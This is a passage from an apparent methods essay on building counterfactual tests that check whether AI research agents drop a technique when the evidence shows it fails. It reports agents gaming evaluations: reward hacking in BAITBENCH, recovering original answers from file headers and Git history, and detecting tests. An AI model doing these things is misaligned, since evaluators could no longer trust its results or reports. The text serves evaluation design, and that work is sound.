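Let d_v be the share of runs that drop the technique in the variant and d_o the share that drop it in the original. The *adaptation score* is

A = d_v − d_o

An agent that always keeps the technique scores 0 − 0 = 0, one that always drops it scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0 on average. An agent that drops the technique where it fails and keeps it elsewhere scores 1 − 0 = 1.

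Suppose an agent drops batch normalization in 26 of 40 runs on the variant and 4 of 40 on the original. Its score is 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55. With n runs in each cell, the standard error is

√( d_v(1 − d_v)/n + d_o(1 − d_o)/n ) = √( 0.65 × 0.35/40 + 0.10 × 0.90/40 ) = 0.089

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 0.38 to 0.72. The agent clearly responds to something that differs between the two tasks, but it still ended 14 of its 40 variant runs with the failing technique.

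If the agent also drops batch normalization in 14 of 40 runs on the null variant, subtracting that share instead gives 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.51. Almost half of the apparent adaptation would then be a reaction to the unusual setup.

Measuring the effect of familiarity takes more runs. Suppose the agent drops the unfamiliar layer in 34 of 40 runs where it fails and 6 of 40 where it works, for a score of 0.70. The gap between this score and the familiar layer's score is 0.15, but its confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.38. The designer would need about 200 runs in each of the four cells to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

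These intervals cover only the variation between runs on one variant, and variants can differ greatly. In Zhang and Li's data, the Claude models followed the reversed evidence in every run on five of the 18 questions and in no run on two others. A designer with 40 runs per cell learns more about agents in general from ten variants with four runs each than from one variant with 40 runs. The interval should then come from resampling whole variants, as Zhang and Li resampled whole questions.

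An agent has dropped the technique if its final program no longer applies it in the plain form that fails. The repairs described earlier, such as frozen statistics or swapped labels, therefore count as dropping it. The designer should test what the program does instead of searching the code for the technique's name, since an agent can leave a layer in the code but bypass it, or write its own copy.

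Asking agents at the end whether the data support their answers can help to sort the runs that kept the technique. When Zhang and Li did this after a reversal, agents that had followed the new evidence claimed full support in 84% of runs, while agents that had kept the old answer claimed it in only 13%.

### Recalling a published exception

An agent can drop batch normalization in the variant because it remembers that the layer fails with small batches. Models often do better on exceptions that are common in their training data. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, they were better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Among alternative guitar tunings, GPT-4 found chord fingerings most accurately in drop-D, which is a common one.

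The designer can identify many of these cases from the predictions collected beforehand. If the model predicted that the technique would fail in the variant, its runs count as missing data, like those of an agent that solves the shoe task from the class names. The designer should then look for a failure that the model does not predict.

The remedy is only partial. If no one has written about a failure, the designer must find and measure it without independent confirmation, and publishing the test makes the failure another known exception.

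An agent may also remember the exception only after a bad result. It might see poor accuracy, print the shape of a batch, see that it holds only two images, and recall what it has read about small batches. This should count as adaptation because the result prompted the recall, and engineers find many faults this way.

### Recognizing the test

Constraints that make a technique fail, such as a data loader that supplies two images at a time and that nobody may change, can look artificial.

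Language models are fairly good at recognizing tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models classify 746 records as tests or real use. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test was rated more test-like than a randomly chosen real session 76% to 89% of the time. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best. Li and colleagues chose the questions that worked best for each model, so the figures measure how well models can detect tests, not how often they consider the possibility during a task.

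*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) classifies the cues that models mention, including a rigid format, memory of the benchmark, and context that suggests someone is testing a particular ability. An unexplained ban on changing the loader is most likely to give the third kind of cue.

An agent that suspects a test equally in all versions may be more careful than in ordinary work, but the difference between versions still reflects its response to the results. The score is misleading if the agent suspects a test only in the variant and looks for the trick. The designer can reduce this risk by putting the same rules in every version, including the original, where the ban is harmless, and by giving the constraint an ordinary cause, such as limited memory on the graphics card.

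A separate model can check whether this has worked. It reads pairs of runs, one on the variant and one on the original, up to the first training result, and picks which is the test. If the disguise works, it should be right about half the time. Both runs should come from the same agent, because Li and colleagues found that differences between the models that wrote real sessions accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how much the sessions looked like tests. No wording can hide the two-image batch, so some risk remains, which only the null variant can measure.

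### Leaks in the files

An edited task may contain traces of the edit. While Zhang and Li were developing their gene questions, one agent found a revealing file name in the header of a compressed (gzip) file and discovered that they had swapped two genes. The data files also came with precomputed summaries that would have shown the original values.

To fix this, Zhang and Li passed every file, including the unedited originals, through the same program. The program removed the summaries, rewrote the headers with a neutral name and a timestamp of zero, and saved all versions in the same way. Each run started in a new folder with a random name. They then audited all 2,944 runs for access to files outside the folder and found none.

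Coding tests have a similar problem because Git, which records every past version of a project, can contain the answer. In a test described in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), an agent that had to fix a bug decided to look up the original fix in the project's history. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) notes that the public version of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench-Pro can contain changes made after the task's starting point. It measures the effect by comparing agents' success rates with and without that later history.

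According to *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), an agent can still retrieve a later version by its identifier after the labels pointing to it are deleted. The study therefore removed the stored versions themselves and stopped 12 runs in which a check found that some remained. An audit found five more leaks in which the agent had read older history that could not be removed without changing the task.

In a machine learning variant, a note about the new loader, a saved result from the original task or a previously trained network could reveal the change. The designer should generate every version from one script, changing only one setting, and give the agent a project with no history. An automatic search should stop the run if it finds any leftovers.

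### Tasks that invite endless tweaking

If a research task gives an agent too much freedom, the agent may never test the technique. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) studies whether agents exploit shortcuts planted in machine learning tasks. In pilot runs, agents improved small language models in two open-ended environments. The researchers concluded that in such tasks an agent "can spend unlimited time tweaking minor parameters", all of it legitimate. The pilots covered few agents and few runs, but they led the researchers to switch to small tasks that use tables of 50 numerical features and run on an ordinary processor.

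In a counterfactual test where batch normalization fails, an agent that spends its whole budget on the learning rate never sees evidence against batch normalization, but the adaptation score treats it the same as an agent that saw the evidence and kept using the technique. Agents are more likely to compare training with and without batch normalization if the task is small, the number of training runs is limited and they can change only a few things. But if the starting code has an on/off switch for batch normalization, the designer has practically told the agent what to compare. The designer should also report how many of the agents' runs included the comparison.

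*BAITBENCH* also shows why the designer should measure accuracy on data the agent never sees. Judges classified 57.1% of its runs as reward hacking, meaning the agent raised the visible score in a way that did not carry over to hidden data. An agent could similarly make a failing technique look successful by fitting its network to the visible test set.

Small pilots can mislead the designer too. In the pilot runs, two of three agents cheated when given the basic instructions, and none of three did when they also had to log their experiments. In the main benchmark, where agents already kept a log, Prasad and colleagues also asked some of them to judge the validity of each experiment. Those agents cheated about as often as the others, in 40 of 71 runs compared with 35 of 63.

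### Released variants in training data

Once a designer publishes a variant, later models may learn the answer in pretraining. They would then drop the technique because they remember the answer, without having to work out that the technique fails.

Generating new instances would not prevent this. Chauhan, who generates new ones for every evaluation, calls the benchmark "contamination-resistant, not contamination-proof". A model exposed to a description of the design might predict an altered exponent for any law, whatever the numbers. Similarly, new photographs would not help if a model had learned that tasks with ten sites are designed to make batch normalization fail.

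A designer can publish the method, the results and a few examples, and keep the other variants private. The private set should include different techniques that fail for different reasons. The designer can then repeat the prediction step with each new model. If the model predicts that the technique will fail in the published variants but not in comparable private ones, the published variants have probably entered its training data. Private variants also lose their value over time, because the agents' developers may log the runs and because a famous technique has a limited number of well-documented ways to fail.

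### Learned distrust of good methods

Developers might also train agents on such variants to make them more responsive to evidence, but the agents could then learn that famous techniques usually fail. The closest evidence comes from *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026; a different Chauhan built the simulated worlds).

Researchers fine-tuned a small language model to misread "at most n" as "fewer than n", then trained it on its own solutions that matched a correct answer key. A typical task was to count the values in a list that were at most 16. The misreading gives a wrong count only if 16 itself is in the list, and all but 4 of the 10,924 training tasks included the limit in this way.

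In the longest run, the model's accuracy on lists that contained the limit rose from 3% to 88%. But on lists without it, where the old misreading gives the right count, the share of answers that were too high rose from 7% to 46%. The model had apparently learned to include the next value up, and in one case it listed 17 among the prices "at most 16". Testing only on lists that contained the limit would have made the run look almost completely successful. Chauhan and colleagues found the same side effect in all four of their main runs but did not establish its cause.

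Similarly, a research agent could learn to drop batch normalization from tasks where dropping it is always right. Suppose that after this training the agent drops the layer in 38 of 40 runs on the variant and 30 of 40 on the original. A test with only the variant would show an improvement from 65% to 95%, but the adaptation score would fall from 0.55 to 0.20.

The obvious remedy is to mix original tasks and null variants into training. Chauhan and colleagues tried something similar by asking the model to write lists without the limit. The model wrote none in 2,061 tasks, so the remedy remains untested. A designer who builds the tasks directly would avoid this problem.

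The proportion of variants also matters. The models that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained learned how often each rule changed, so an agent trained on equal numbers of originals and variants might learn that famous techniques fail half the time. A realistic mix would contain few variants, which would make the switch slow to learn. In the text game, 80 successful groups of attempts gave a 90% chance of learning. If one task in 50 were a variant, and every group of attempts on a variant included a success, reaching 80 successful groups would take 4,000 tasks.

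It is also unknown whether training can stop a model from relying on a problem's surface features. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports that language models apply the wrong strategy to ordinary questions written like riddles, and leaves open whether fine-tuning would help. Until someone tests this, it is safer to use counterfactual variants only for evaluation, and to compare any model that is trained on them with its earlier version on ordinary tasks.

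### The objection from legitimate knowledge

A researcher might object that this kind of test penalizes good practice. Nobody expects an engineer to rediscover batch normalization, and people publish results partly so that others can skip the experiments. Wang and colleagues' measurements support the objection. In five language model training setups, they had Opus 5 choose three experiments out of 16 and measured how much gain it lost by missing the best one. With no records to learn from, it lost 77% less than random choice did, so its prior was very valuable.

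An agent can use prior knowledge and still get a perfect adaptation score. For example, it scores 1 without running a comparison if it reads the code, remembers that batch normalization works poorly with small batches, and uses group normalization in the variant and batch normalization in the original. Zhang and Li's evidence-grounded accuracy likewise doesn't penalize prior knowledge, as long as the answer responds to the data. Scoring also shouldn't penalize an agent for trying the famous technique first, for keeping it after one unfavourable comparison when the noise justifies this, or for repairing it.

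A stronger version of the objection is that checking a famous technique is often not worthwhile. Suppose the technique fails in one task in 50 and lowers accuracy by 10 points there. An agent that never checks loses an average of 0.2 points per task. If spending the computing time for the check elsewhere would add 0.3 points, never checking is the better policy. In that case, a low adaptation score is no reason to avoid the agent for routine work.

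But this argument doesn't apply to an agent that made the comparison, saw a clear loss and submitted the technique anyway, because it already had the information. The designer should therefore divide the runs in which the agent kept the technique by whether it had seen a clear loss. If the agent never made the comparison in nine of the example's 14 runs and saw a clear loss in the other five, only those five are cases of persistence. In the other nine, skipping the comparison may have been a good decision about how to use the budget.
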